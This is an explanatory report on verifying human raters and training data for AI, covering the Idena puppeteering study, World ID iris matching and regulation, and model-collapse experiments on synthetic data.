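People may still be pressured to reveal who they are. Websites can track visitors through their browsers, and a dishonest one could ask for a passport photo on the pretext of renewing a credential. If verified accounts keep misbehaving, honest users may feel they have to give their names to be trusted. Adler and colleagues suggest standardising how services recheck credentials, which would make unusual requests easier to spot.

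But paid raters probably lose much of this privacy from the start, because the platform that pays them usually learns their names and bank details. Unlinkable credentials are more useful to unpaid participants, such as voters on Arena.

### What users say they want

In October 2024, Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people, mostly from the United States and Europe. The participants were unusually well prepared to understand personhood credentials, since 65% had a background in technology and 87% had at least a bachelor's degree, so the results are weak evidence of how the general public would react.

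Participants trusted governments most as issuers, but some preferred private companies for social media and chatbots. One woman didn't want a government credential for social media because it would add another layer of surveillance. But she liked the idea of verification in general, because she earned much of her income from online studies and suspected that bots were taking her places. Another participant would rather keep using email, because she at least knew what information she was giving away.

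Several worried that holders would sell or share their credentials, or that relatives who helped set one up would keep access to it. They proposed checking faces or fingerprints at login or at random moments, and blocking logins from unfamiliar locations. These checks would make credentials harder to lend, but would also take away some of the privacy the credentials are supposed to protect.

### How Idena tested for people

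Idena is a blockchain network launched in August 2019 to give each person one account, one vote and an equal share of the rewards. It is a good test of whether people let others use their identities, because its personhood checks worked well and its transactions are public. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces the network's history up to May 2022.

Every one to three weeks, all participants had to log in at the same moment and solve six puzzles within two minutes. Each puzzle showed the same pictures in two different orders, one of which told a story. Other participants had made the puzzles, starting from a pair of random words. A new account had to pass four of these sessions to gain full status as a "human".

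The design comes close to satisfying Douceur's condition that everyone take a test at the same time with nearly equal resources, because the resource is two minutes of human attention. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotal evidence, that a few unusually quick people could manage two accounts, and very rarely three. They report that bots failed to create fake accounts in this period. Today's models would probably do much better at the puzzles, but that doesn't change what we can learn about people from the episode.

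Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's earnings in the account, and anyone with the private key could withdraw this money by closing the account. A seller could keep a copy of the key, take the money after the sale and leave the buyer with nothing. The amount a seller could take grew as the account aged, which gave buyers good reason to stay away.

### Paid people and the operators behind them

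Operators found that they could hire people instead of buying their accounts. They paid people to solve the puzzles and kept control of the private keys, sometimes by giving participants modified software that hid the keys. Ohlhaver and colleagues call these operators *puppeteers*. In December 2020, a puppeteer in Russia told the Idena team about finding more than 500 people willing to solve the puzzles, or find others to solve them, for payment in local currency.

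An account typically earned about $14 per session. By the paper's estimates of median wages, that was more than six hours' pay in Russia and 19 hours' pay in Indonesia, easily enough for both the participant and the operator to profit. Idena put warnings on the puzzle pages, but they had little effect.

The network had no good way to count these accounts until March 2021, when it let people group their accounts openly into pools. Pools were cheaper to run and grew quickly. The share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% in June 2021 to 27% in May 2022.

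The researchers then examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In each, they found accounts making the same kind of transaction at the same time or one right after another, which suggests that someone other than the participants held the keys. Money also flowed from the accounts to the operators. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same operator, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 separate entities.

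| Group, May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% |
| All pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| The 23 entities behind the largest pools | At least 40% | 48% |
| The three largest entities | 19% | 24% |

The network had about 15,000 accounts at the time, so the 23 entities controlled around 260 each on average.

The evidence that outsiders controlled these accounts is strong, but it's less clear what the participants understood, because a person who knowingly hands over a key for convenience leaves the same trail as someone who has never heard of a key. The researchers infer that most were uninformed, partly because they found no advertising for key-keeping services and no customer complaints, and partly because participants in countries with weak legal systems would have struggled to hold an operator to account. Two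 operators with about 14% of accounts between them confirmed that they paid people. An operator in Egypt shared an image of children doing the puzzles, though it's unclear whether the children were paid.

Two of the three authors own Idena's currency, and one of them founded the network. That interest would normally give them a reason to play the problem down, so it casts little doubt on the main finding. The 40% figure is a minimum because they did not examine 84 medium-sized pools.

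Whether the participants understood the arrangement makes little difference to someone collecting ratings. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 honest raters preferred answer A to answer B. If the raters came from a network like Idena and the three largest operators told their participants to choose B, A's expected share would fall to about 59%. If all 23 operators did so, A's share would fall to about 44% and B would win, even though a different real person had passed the check for nearly every account.

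Idena protected its votes by giving each pool a single vote once pools were visible. As a result, pools with more than 15 accounts had only 2.4% of the voting power, although they held 61% of accounts. This worked because operators had a financial reason to declare their pools, which an operator secretly running hundreds of raters would not have.

### Whether better enrolment would help

A stricter identity check would have made little difference on Idena. Iris scans and passport checks are good at stopping bots and duplicate enrolments, but nearly all of Idena's accounts already belonged to different real people. The problem arose after enrolment, as it does when someone with genuine documents rents out a crowdwork account.

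Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that puppeteering could also happen on World ID. They cite allegations that people have sold World ID accounts, and warn against assuming that a system with such sales is safe from puppeteering. On Idena, operators turned to renting people's time after the network made accounts hard to sell. Outright sales may simply reflect a lack of protection against them.

There are two good reasons to expect people to rent out other credentials less often than Idena accounts. Idena paid people just for passing its test, so every account was worth money, but a personhood credential system doesn't have to pay its users. Adler and colleagues also point out that a person with only one credential has more to lose by parting with it. Few people would rent out the credential they need for their bank and their doctor.

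A rater could use her credential to open an account on Amber, then rent out the account and keep the credential. If Amber later banned the account, no other service would find out, because the system is designed to prevent services from sharing that information. This unlinkability makes renting less risky for the holder. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a credential can verify unlimited accounts. A limit of one account per person reduces what each holder can rent out, but a farm's operator can still recruit more holders.

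Whether renting pays depends mostly on how often the platform rechecks its workers. An operator's profit from one account over a month is roughly

$$\text{profit} = R - W - Np$$

where $R$ is what the account earns, $W$ is the cost of doing the work, $N$ is the number of checks and $p$ is what the real holder charges for each one. Suppose that an account earns $400 a month and a chatbot can do the work for $20 (these numbers are made up). If the holder wants $50 per check, the operator makes $330 with monthly checks and $180 with weekly ones, but loses $620 with a check on each of 20 working days. If the holder accepts $14, the typical reward on Idena, even daily checks leave the operator with $100.

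Cheap AI makes this worse than it was on Idena. An operator who rents a rater's account can now have AI do the rating, so $W$ is close to zero and the real person has to do only the checks.

Cryptography can't fully solve the problem either. Researchers have developed proofs that somebody has unrestricted access to a private key, and these would stop people from selling a binding promise to use the key in a certain way. But Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that such a proof doesn't show that the person with access is the right one. Face checks at login come closer to showing this, but with the loss of privacy that Ide and Sharma's participants were proposing to accept. They also wouldn't have caught Idena's paid participants, who turned up for every test themselves.

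The 40% figure probably doesn't transfer to other systems, because it comes from a small network that paid everyone the same amount regardless of local wages. But a similar figure for personhood credentials might be impossible to obtain. Ohlhaver and colleagues could count the puppeteers' accounts because Idena published every transaction, and they expect future operators to conceal their activity. A labelling platform could still notice that 260 of its raters were paid into the same bank account. If an operator spread those raters over ten platforms, each would see about 26 of them, and the credentials would prevent the platforms from linking these groups.

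## World ID and proving uniqueness with an iris scan

World ID tries to give each person a single anonymous credential by scanning their irises, the coloured rings around the pupils. Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded, develops the project and called it Worldcoin until 2024. World ID relies mainly on one visit to the *Orb*, a scanner about the size of a football, whereas Idena retested its participants every few weeks.

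About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, according to a company figure in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*. Roughly 1.1 million of them were in North America, so a developer that wanted American raters would have a fairly small pool.

People can also validate a World ID with a selfie or a government identity document, and each service decides which check to require. A "verified human" on one site may therefore have passed a much weaker test than on another. Blockworks' *Story Protocol, World prepare for AI-saturated ‘dead internet theory’ future* gave an earlier count of 13 million, which covered only people who had visited an Orb. It is less clear whether all of the 17.9 million in the later count had visited one.

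### From an eye to a string of bits

The Orb photographs the face and eyes, then turns the pattern of the iris into a string of zeros and ones called an *iris code*. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, which reproduces an older version of the project's whitepaper, explains the traditional method. Software applies small wave-shaped filters to patches of the iris, and each filter responds to light and dark bands of a certain width and direction. The software records only where the bands fall, rounded to one of four positions, which takes two bits. It leaves out the strength of the response, which varies with lighting and contrast and would make the code less stable.

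The *Hamming distance* between two codes is the share of bits that don't match. The codes 10110010 and 10010110 differ in two places out of eight, so their distance is 0.25. Unrelated codes have a distance of about 0.5, because about half the bits agree by chance. In the whitepaper's demonstration, fewer than a fifth of the bits changed even when added noise made the iris texture unrecognisable.

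Eight bits would be far too few to tell people apart. If every bit were an independent coin toss, two unrelated eight-bit codes would differ in two places or fewer about 14% of the time. With the same cutoff of a quarter of the bits, two unrelated 80-bit codes would match about once in 230,000 comparisons. Real iris codes are longer, although their bits aren't fully independent.

### Comparing codes that nobody can read

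World has to compare each newcomer's iris code with all the earlier ones to stop people from enrolling more than once. It divides this job among several organisations, each of which holds only a *share* of every code. World calls this method Anonymized Multi-Party Computation.

A toy example shows how two parties can calculate with numbers that neither of them knows. Suppose that counting wraps round at 100, as a clock's does at 12. To hide the number 7, software picks 52 at random for the first party and gives 55 to the second, since 52 + 55 = 107, which wraps to 7. To hide 9, it gives them 31 and 78. The first party adds its shares and gets 83. The second gets 133, which wraps to 33. Adding 83 and 33 gives 116, which wraps to 16, the sum of 7 and 9, and neither party has seen the 7 or the 9.

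Comparing iris codes also involves multiplication, which requires the organisations to exchange messages, but the aim is still for them to learn whether a new code is close enough to an old one to count as a match, without learning either code. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes World's assurance that the organisations "never have access to the underlying data". Splitting the codes into shares protects against a thief who breaks into one organisation, but not against enough of the organisations pooling their shares.

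### What World keeps

Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2025) says the Orb keeps the photographs and iris code only for the seconds verification takes. The Orb encrypts them, sends them to the user's phone and permanently deletes its own copy. The company says it retains nothing, so "you alone have a copy of your personal data".

That last claim is true only if the shares don't count as personal data. The policy doesn't mention them, but the organisations must keep them, because a system that kept nothing couldn't recognise an eye it had already scanned. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) similarly argues that even if World doesn't store the images, the code derived from them exists somewhere and somebody could steal it.

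Privacy Guides expects that a theft would let criminals impersonate victims more convincingly and leave victims struggling to recover their accounts. A stolen iris code doesn't contain the private key on the victim's phone, so it wouldn't by itself let a thief use the victim's World ID. But anyone who reassembled the codes and could photograph a person's eyes might find out whether that person had enrolled, and the victim couldn't change their irises to prevent this.

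### Wrong matches among 18 million people

The comparison can go wrong in two ways. A *false match* pairs a newcomer with a stranger, so the system turns away somebody who has never enrolled. A *false non-match* fails to pair a returning person with their own earlier scan, so that person gets another credential. If the *false match rate* (FMR) is the chance that two unrelated eyes match, a newcomer compared with $N$ enrolled people should expect

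$$N \times \text{FMR}$$

wrong matches. The whitepaper cites a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for a system that John Daugman, the computer scientist who invented iris codes, reported on. With 18 million people enrolled, that gives 18,000,000 × 0.00000011, or about two wrong matches for each new person. World would be rejecting nearly everybody.

It can avoid this by rejecting a newcomer only when both eyes match the same stranger. This squares the rate for one eye, and the expected number of wrong matches falls to 0.0000002. If a match in either eye were enough, the expected number would instead double to about four. The table applies this calculation to the three systems in the whitepaper, including an early, deliberately cautious estimate of how iris recognition would perform outdoors.

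| System | Expected wrong matches if either eye counts | Chance of a wrong match if both eyes must match | Repeat enrolments missed if both eyes must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cautious estimate | 36 | 1 in 56,000 | 1.0% |
| Daugman's system | 4 | 1 in 4.6 million | 0.03% |
| NEC's system | 0.36 | 1 in 560 million | 8.8% |

The whitepaper concludes that World can reach billions of people only by requiring both eyes to match. At Daugman's rate, about two people would have been wrongly matched with someone already enrolled as enrolment grew to 18 million. With eight billion enrolled, each newcomer's chance of a wrong match would still be only about 1 in 10,000.

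These figures assume that the two eyes make mistakes independently. They also wrongly treat the false match rate as fixed. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* calls it a common error to multiply a quoted rate by the database's size, because operators make the cutoff stricter as the database grows. With iris codes, a tiny adjustment makes false matches much rarer.

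However, a stricter cutoff makes the system miss more people who come back. The figures in the last column of the table don't grow with enrolment, since a returning person has only their own earlier scan to match. If 180,000 people, 1% of the total, tried to enrol again, Daugman's system would let through about 50 of them, the cautious estimate implies about 1,800, and NEC's rates imply nearly 16,000.

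Independent testing suggests that iris matching is less accurate than the table shows. In a 2018 NIST evaluation of iris software, the most accurate system using both eyes missed about 1 in 150 people who were in a database of 160,000, when set to produce one false alarm per 1,000 searches. At the same setting, searching a database of 18 million would produce a false alarm for roughly one newcomer in nine. World would need a stricter setting, which would miss more than 1 in 150 people already in the database.

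The NIST test used images from the field. World's whitepaper says the Orb's images have more than ten times the resolution of a typical iris scanner's, and that the project's own software came close to Daugman's rates outside the laboratory. That may well be right, but the project was assessing its own product.

Either set of figures is probably good enough for someone buying ratings. A person who enrols twice gets only two votes, which is a small problem compared with the roughly 260 accounts that each of the Idena operators had. False matches matter more to the people World turns away, who can't easily prove that the matching enrolment belongs to someone else.

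### What a service receives

A service that accepts World ID gets a zero-knowledge proof and a nullifier, the code that stops a rater from opening two accounts on the same platform. In the simple design described earlier, the nullifier depended on the user's private key and the service's name. According to World's code documentation, in version 4 of the protocol it depends on the user, the service and an *action* that the service names.

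The choice of action determines which repeats a platform can detect. If the labelling platform Amber asks for a proof for the action "open an account", a rater who tries to open a second account produces the same code, and Amber can refuse her. A leaderboard could use a new action each month, such as "vote in June", to limit each person to one vote a month. But a platform that used a new action for every task would get a new code each time, and couldn't tell from the codes whether 500 ratings came from 500 people or from one.

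The protocol also has *session* proofs, which let a service recognise a returning account. According to World's documentation, the code in a session proof, unlike an ordinary nullifier, does not guarantee uniqueness. A developer told only that "every rating came with a World ID proof" therefore doesn't know whether anyone checked for duplicates.

World released this fourth version on 17 April 2026. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, the credential used to be tied to one device. Users now have an account that works on several phones and tablets, and they can replace its keys or recover it after losing a device. Coinlive describes the account as an entry in a public registry, with an optional "recovery agent" to help users who lose their keys.

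Under the earlier formula, replacing a key would have changed the nullifier and let the same person in again. World now uses a group of computers to help generate the nullifier with an *oblivious pseudorandom function*, a calculation to which they contribute their own secret without seeing the input. The nullifier can then be tied to the account and stay the same when the user changes keys. The scheme's privacy now depends partly on these computers, just as the privacy of the iris codes depends on the organisations that hold the shares.

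Having several keys may make accounts easier to lend, because a holder can authorise another person's phone without giving up her own. It may also make accounts riskier to buy, if the seller can recover the account and cancel the buyer's key. Idena had a similar protection, and operators there responded by renting people's time instead.

### Regulators and courts

Data protection authorities have ruled against World repeatedly, on quite different grounds.

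| Authority | Decision | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's data protection agency, March 2024 | Stop collecting data for up to three months and block what it had | Complaints of poor information, scans of minors and no way to withdraw consent |
| Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, May 2024 | Stop scanning | Face and iris images were unnecessary and excessive, and World kept them too long |
| Bavaria's data protection office, December 2024 | Offer deletion that complies with EU law, and delete some earlier data | Insufficient legal basis for part of the data, and the right to erasure |
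| Brazil's data protection authority, January 2025 | Stop paying people for scans | Payment may prevent consent from being free |
| Kenya's High Court, May 2025 | Delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days | No adequate impact assessment, and consent obtained through payment |

Spain acted under an emergency provision of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and its National High Court refused to suspend the order. The company later agreed to stay out of Spain while the Bavarian investigation continued. Bavaria led the European case because Tools for Humanity has its EU base there. In Hong Kong, where World had scanned the irises of 8,302 people, the commissioner objected to World keeping images for up to ten years to train its own recognition software.

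Some of these rulings concern practices World has since changed. It adopted split storage in May 2024 and said it had deleted its old collection of iris codes. Its current policy of deleting images from the Orb also addresses much of the Hong Kong complaint about retention.

In the Bavarian case, World appealed on the question of whether its split codes are anonymous. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so if World is right, users have no legal right to have the shares deleted. World can argue that no single organisation can identify anyone from its share. But the purpose of the shares is to let the system, using them together, recognise a person who returns.

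Deletion also conflicts with uniqueness. If a user can have every trace of her iris removed, she can enrol again the next day under a new identity. Otherwise, her decision to enrol, made in a few minutes at an Orb, binds her for life. World could let people delete their other data and still refuse to enrol them again, but it would have to keep a record that identifies their irises.

Payment is the main issue in Brazil and Kenya. In many countries, World has given people its own cryptocurrency for being scanned. In Kenya in 2023, the reward was worth about $50, and long queues formed. The Brazilian authority reasoned that such an offer could interfere with people's free choice, especially if they were in need, and rejected World's appeal in February 2025. In October 2025, regulators in Colombia and the Philippines also ordered World to stop processing people's data.

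Brazil's authority counted it against World that people couldn't undo what they had agreed to. An AI developer that required a World ID from its raters would face a version of the same objection. One could reply that people accept money for far more dangerous things than a photograph of their eyes, and that crowd workers also give up personal data for pay, but those workers can leave a platform.

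### Accounts for sale

Paying people to enrol also attracts people who enrol to get the credential for someone else. In May 2023, the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reported that a black market in China was selling World IDs verified by people in poorer countries, at prices from about $30. The project acknowledged that some people had taken payment to enrol a World ID that went to a third party's app.

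The reports don't show how many accounts changed hands, and they describe a much earlier version of the system, but the price is still informative. The earlier example of manipulating a chatbot ranking needed 450 accounts, which cost $22,500 at $50 each. At $30 each, they would cost $13,500. An iris scan makes it very hard for one person to create 450 identities, but it doesn't change the price at which 450 people would sell theirs.

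World has a check that makes bought accounts less useful. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Roberts, 2026) describes how a user proves who they are on a Zoom call. The user's phone camera takes a picture, and the app compares it with the encrypted record from the Orb. A buyer's face wouldn't match the seller's record. The check supports presence and continuity, the claims that crowdwork platforms find hardest to secure after enrolment. It doesn't require a central database of faces.

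However, a platform has to request the check often. A seller willing to look into the camera once a week for a few dollars defeats a weekly check, by the earlier calculation for rented accounts.

### Businesses that have signed up

Most of World's partners want to stop fraud or impersonation. In April 2026, Axios reported that Zoom planned to use World ID against fake participants in video calls and that Docusign was testing it for signatures. Tinder was extending a pilot program from Japan to the United States. World also announced a tool for reserving concert tickets for verified people.

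By October, World was seeking business from the financial industry. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes an offering that combines cryptographic credentials, verification of AI agents and *liveness checks*, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera. Roberts says that Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck are adopting the technology, and that financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. People who pass the check on Zoom get a blue badge.

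This is progress since April, when VanEck was only testing an Orb and Zoom's integration was still a plan. Bain Capital's adoption is weaker evidence of outside demand because its cryptocurrency arm was one of two investors that bought $135 million of World's tokens in May 2025. The badge also has a different purpose from the original credential. Roberts reports that it signals that participants are who they claim to be, whereas a personhood credential is not supposed to involve their identity.

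### Proofs that an AI agent can carry

World ID users can now also delegate their proof to an AI agent. The proof shows a website that the agent is acting for a real person, so the website can limit that person to one free trial, however many agents they use.

Okta, which manages logins for businesses, is building a related product called Human Principal. According to UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There?*, the product will let online services verify the person behind an agent's action and apply rules to that person, and World ID will be among the first integrations. Services could set limits for each verified person, no matter how many agents that person runs.

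This is a sensible way to deal with automated traffic, and it follows one of the uses that Adler and colleagues had in mind. It also changes what a proof means. When only people could present a World ID, a proof at least suggested that someone had picked up a phone. With delegation, it shows that someone is accountable for the visit, but that person may not be taking part in it.

Suppose Amber allows each verified person 100 ratings a day, and a rater delegates her proof to an agent, which completes all 100. The proof still shows that the account belongs to one unique person, and Amber's limit works as intended, but no person was present or made the judgements. If Amber can tell delegated proofs from ordinary ones, it can refuse them. It still couldn't detect a rater who approves each login herself and then lets a program do the rating.

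With a face check at the start of the session, Amber would know that the right person was there at nine o'clock, but would need other evidence of who did the rating at ten.

### Little use in training data so far

Investors have noticed that AI developers need verified people. *The World Network Opportunity Request for Builders*, a list of app ideas from the venture capital firm Variant, suggests that World's users could earn money from surveys, polls and data labelling. It also says that Story, a blockchain platform for licensing creative work and data, uses human verification to collect training data.

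Blockworks reported that a partnership between Story and World would let users connect a World ID to their Story account, register a piece of content and offer it for a fee, including for AI training. The World ID would add evidence that a person controlled the account, but it wouldn't show that the person had made the content.

The clearest example of using World ID to attest that training data comes from humans is PureSapiens, a hackathon project listed by Chainlink, a company that connects blockchains to outside data. The process starts with sessions by people who have a World ID. A network of computers evaluates the sessions and must agree on which ones to use for training. The network then signs a record of the chosen batch and stores it on a blockchain, where anyone can check it.

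PureSapiens would protect integrity well if its assumptions held, including that all the computing happens on secure hardware. But the claim in its description that "World ID guarantees human origin" is wrong, because a person with a World ID could paste a chatbot's answers into every session. PureSapiens would then produce a permanent public record that a verified human had submitted them.

Poseidon, a larger project linked to Story, pays people to contribute data such as recordings of their speech. Story's *Introducing Numo* (2026) reports that Poseidon's first test app collected more than 33,000 hours in three weeks. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, contributors could use Poseidon on the web or through a small app inside World's app. Neither account shows that contributors needed a World ID, and those who used the web may not have had one.

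Checking uniqueness could be very useful for some kinds of training data, such as speech. Poseidon wants recordings in many dialects and accents, so the number of speakers matters as much as the number of hours. If each contributor supplied half an hour, 33,000 hours would represent 66,000 voices. But if some contributors had ten accounts each, the developer would have far fewer voices than it thought. Limiting each person to one account would prevent that. The developer would still have to check whether the voices were real, because a verified person can upload synthetic speech as easily as a chatbot's text.

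## Model collapse experiments and how much human text a corpus needs

World ID and similar checks apply to people who sign up, but most of a pretraining corpus comes from web pages whose writers never dealt with an AI developer. The main reason to want proof that people wrote those pages is model collapse, the decline in model quality that repeated training on earlier models' output can cause. How much proof a developer needs depends on how much machine-made text a corpus can contain before collapse occurs.

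### Training on copies of copies

The best-known experiment trained a chain of language models, each on the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, started with OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model generate the 64 tokens after each block. These continuations became the next model's entire training set, and the team repeated the process for nine generations.

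The study measured performance by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Models trained on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

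Rare things disappear first, because a model can learn only from what happens to be in its sample. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions some regional custom, and each model trains on 1,000 documents generated by the previous one. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its sample perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the next batch doesn't mention the custom, and then no later model can learn it. The chance that it has vanished rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare cases often concern marginalised groups.

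In the experiment, each generation's output replaced all earlier data. The team also ran a version in which each generation still trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance got only slightly worse. This version seems closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay up when a new model comes out.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with keeping all of it. They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns its weights from real data. It then generates new answers, with some random noise added, for the next model to learn from. After $n$ generations, the expected squared error is

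$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

if each batch replaces the last, a result from earlier work by other researchers, and

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

if the batches accumulate. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $d$ is the number of inputs and $T$ is the number of examples in each batch. The sum in the second formula never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645, however many generations follow.

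The sum stays small because the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the accumulated data. Its noise moves the weights $1/i$ as far, which adds a term proportional to $1/i^2$ to the squared error. With ten inputs, 111 examples per batch and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After ten generations, the error is 1.0 if each new batch replaces the old data and about 0.155 if the batches accumulate.

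Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone might have explained the benefit. To check, the paper considers a third case, in which each model trains on as much data as under accumulation, but all of it comes from the latest model. The error then grows slowly but without limit, with the sum of $1/i$.

| What each new model trains on | Error after 10 generations, as a multiple of the first model's | After 100 generations |
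|---|---|---|
| The latest batch only | 10 | 100 |
| The latest model's output only, in growing amounts | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Everything so far, including the real data | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The team found the same pattern in small language models trained on TinyStories, a set of very simple children's stories. Over five generations, error on held-out stories rose when newly generated stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so even the "real" data wasn't written by people. The experiment is good evidence for keeping the original data, but it didn't test whether that data has to be human.

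Accumulation didn't fully protect a model that generated celebrity faces. Its error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

### A fixed training budget

Training each new model on all the data collected so far also takes more compute each time. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, tested a middle case in which real and synthetic data accumulate, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Performance worsened slowly, without the explosive decline that replacement caused.

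The decline makes sense because the original data become a smaller part of each sample. In one test, the team repeatedly trained Google's language model Gemma 2 2B on about 12,500 examples. If every generation adds as many examples as there were originally, a random sample for the tenth model contains about 1,250 original examples, and a sample for the hundredth contains about 125. A developer that knew which examples were original could include more of them, so knowing where data came from has some value even when nobody discards any data.

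The paper's first version, from 2024, also found that a suitable amount of synthetic data improved performance on real text when real examples were scarce, but that synthetic data made performance worse when real examples were plentiful.

### The claim about 1%

A more alarming result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They report that a training set in which as little as 1% of the data is synthetic can reach a point where adding more data no longer helps. In the simplest version of their regression model, the error is approximately

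$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + p^2c^2$$

where $N$ is the total number of examples, $p$ is the synthetic share and $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic data depart from the real relationship. More data shrink the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below $p^2c^2$ unless the synthetic share itself falls.

Suppose that in this formula $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1 and there are 100 inputs. With 1% synthetic data the floor is 0.0001, and the ordinary error doesn't get that low until the training set reaches a million examples. With 10% synthetic data the floor is 0.01, which the ordinary error reaches at only 10,000 examples. Because the synthetic share is squared, a little contamination does far less harm than the phrase "as little as 1%" suggests.

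The paper also counts as synthetic any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data used for testing. Wrong answers from careless people could therefore create the same floor, even if the answers were proven to be human. In a more realistic test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, synthetic stories slowed the improvement from more data. Dohmatob and colleagues expected the improvement to stop eventually but did not observe this.

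The results with accumulating data don't contradict this one, because the two teams define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that grows without limit, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues also use it for a permanent gap. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, and two teams looking at the same graph disagreed about whether it showed collapse or evidence that collapse had been avoided.

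Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely. In the simplest mathematical model from the Nature paper by Shumailov and colleagues, the time to total collapse grows with the amount of data. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing collapse begin. Three of the four authors also worked on the studies of accumulating data, so they are defending their own position. They still expect models to lose some rare cases, but say it is unclear how many or how quickly.

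Losing rare categories is the harm worth worrying about, and an average error can easily hide it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to use measurements from one generation to estimate the chance that a model's coverage of a rare category will later fall below a set level.

### Adding fresh human text

Most of these experiments used real data only at the start, but people continue to write. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, studied what happens when each new batch mixes fresh human data with the latest model's output, and nobody labels which is which. Their language model is very simple and learns only how often each word follows a given context. If every batch has the same large size and each model trains only on the latest one, the error settles at about

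$$\frac{R_\infty}{R_0} \approx \frac{1}{1-(1-h)^2}$$

times the first model's error, where $h$ is the human share. If the batches keep growing, the error eventually falls to zero for any fixed human share above zero.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, combined fresh human data with accumulation. They estimated the average and spread of data that follow a bell curve, again without labels. The estimates converge on the true values with any fixed share of human data, and even with a shrinking share if it shrinks very slowly, but convergence can take an extremely long time.

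The table compares the two results. The last column shows how many times larger the accumulated dataset must become to halve the squared error in the estimated average, when the dataset is already large.

| Human share of each new batch | Lasting error if only the latest batch is used, as a multiple of the first model's | Growth in data needed to halve the error if everything is kept |
|---|---|---|
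| 1% | 50 | About 10¹⁵ times |
| 10% | 5.3 | 32 times |
| 25% | 2.3 | 4 times |
| 76% | 1.06 | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.01 | 2 times |

With entirely human data, halving the error also takes twice as much data. Machine-made text therefore doesn't change the rate of improvement as long as it makes up less than half of each new batch, although the error is somewhat higher throughout. Turgeman and Tirer conclude that perfectly identifying the human samples has a limited benefit below that threshold, however much data a developer collects, but that the benefit keeps growing with the dataset above it. When 90% to 95% of new data is machine-made and the dataset has reached a million samples, perfect identification helps about as much as having 1,000 times as many human samples.

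Image models behave roughly the same way. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that a model's output drifts apart over the generations with 10% fresh data but remains stable with 90%. Turgeman and Tirer trained a small image generator on accumulating data and found that it improved more slowly as the synthetic share rose. With a large synthetic share, it eventually stopped improving, which their theory doesn't predict.

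Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contain machine-made text. If so, the 76% row roughly matches the web as a whole. But the theory concerns the share of machine-made text in each new batch, which could be higher among recently written pages. Also, in the theory, all the machine-made text a model learns from is its own earlier output, whereas the web contains text from many different models, which may make different mistakes.

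Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that if a second dataset contains no new information from the real source, no model trained on it can beat the best use of the original data. Keeping the original data therefore prevents a decline, but a model needs new information, such as that in fresh human data, to learn anything more about the world.

### What real corpora show

The best evidence from ordinary web text comes from FineWeb, a public collection of English web pages released in 2024 by the AI company Hugging Face. The company built it from 96 web crawls by the nonprofit Common Crawl, trained two small language models on text from each crawl, and counted phrases that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "as a large language model". These phrases were about equally common in every crawl until early 2023, then rose steeply.

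Models trained on the newest crawls still performed well. The makers concluded that machine-made text didn't seem to do drastic harm, at least in small training runs. Crawls differ in many other ways, so a small harmful effect could have gone unnoticed. The newest ones also date from early 2024, when the web contained less machine-made text than it does now. But if small amounts of such text were as harmful as some early headlines suggested, the effect probably would have shown.

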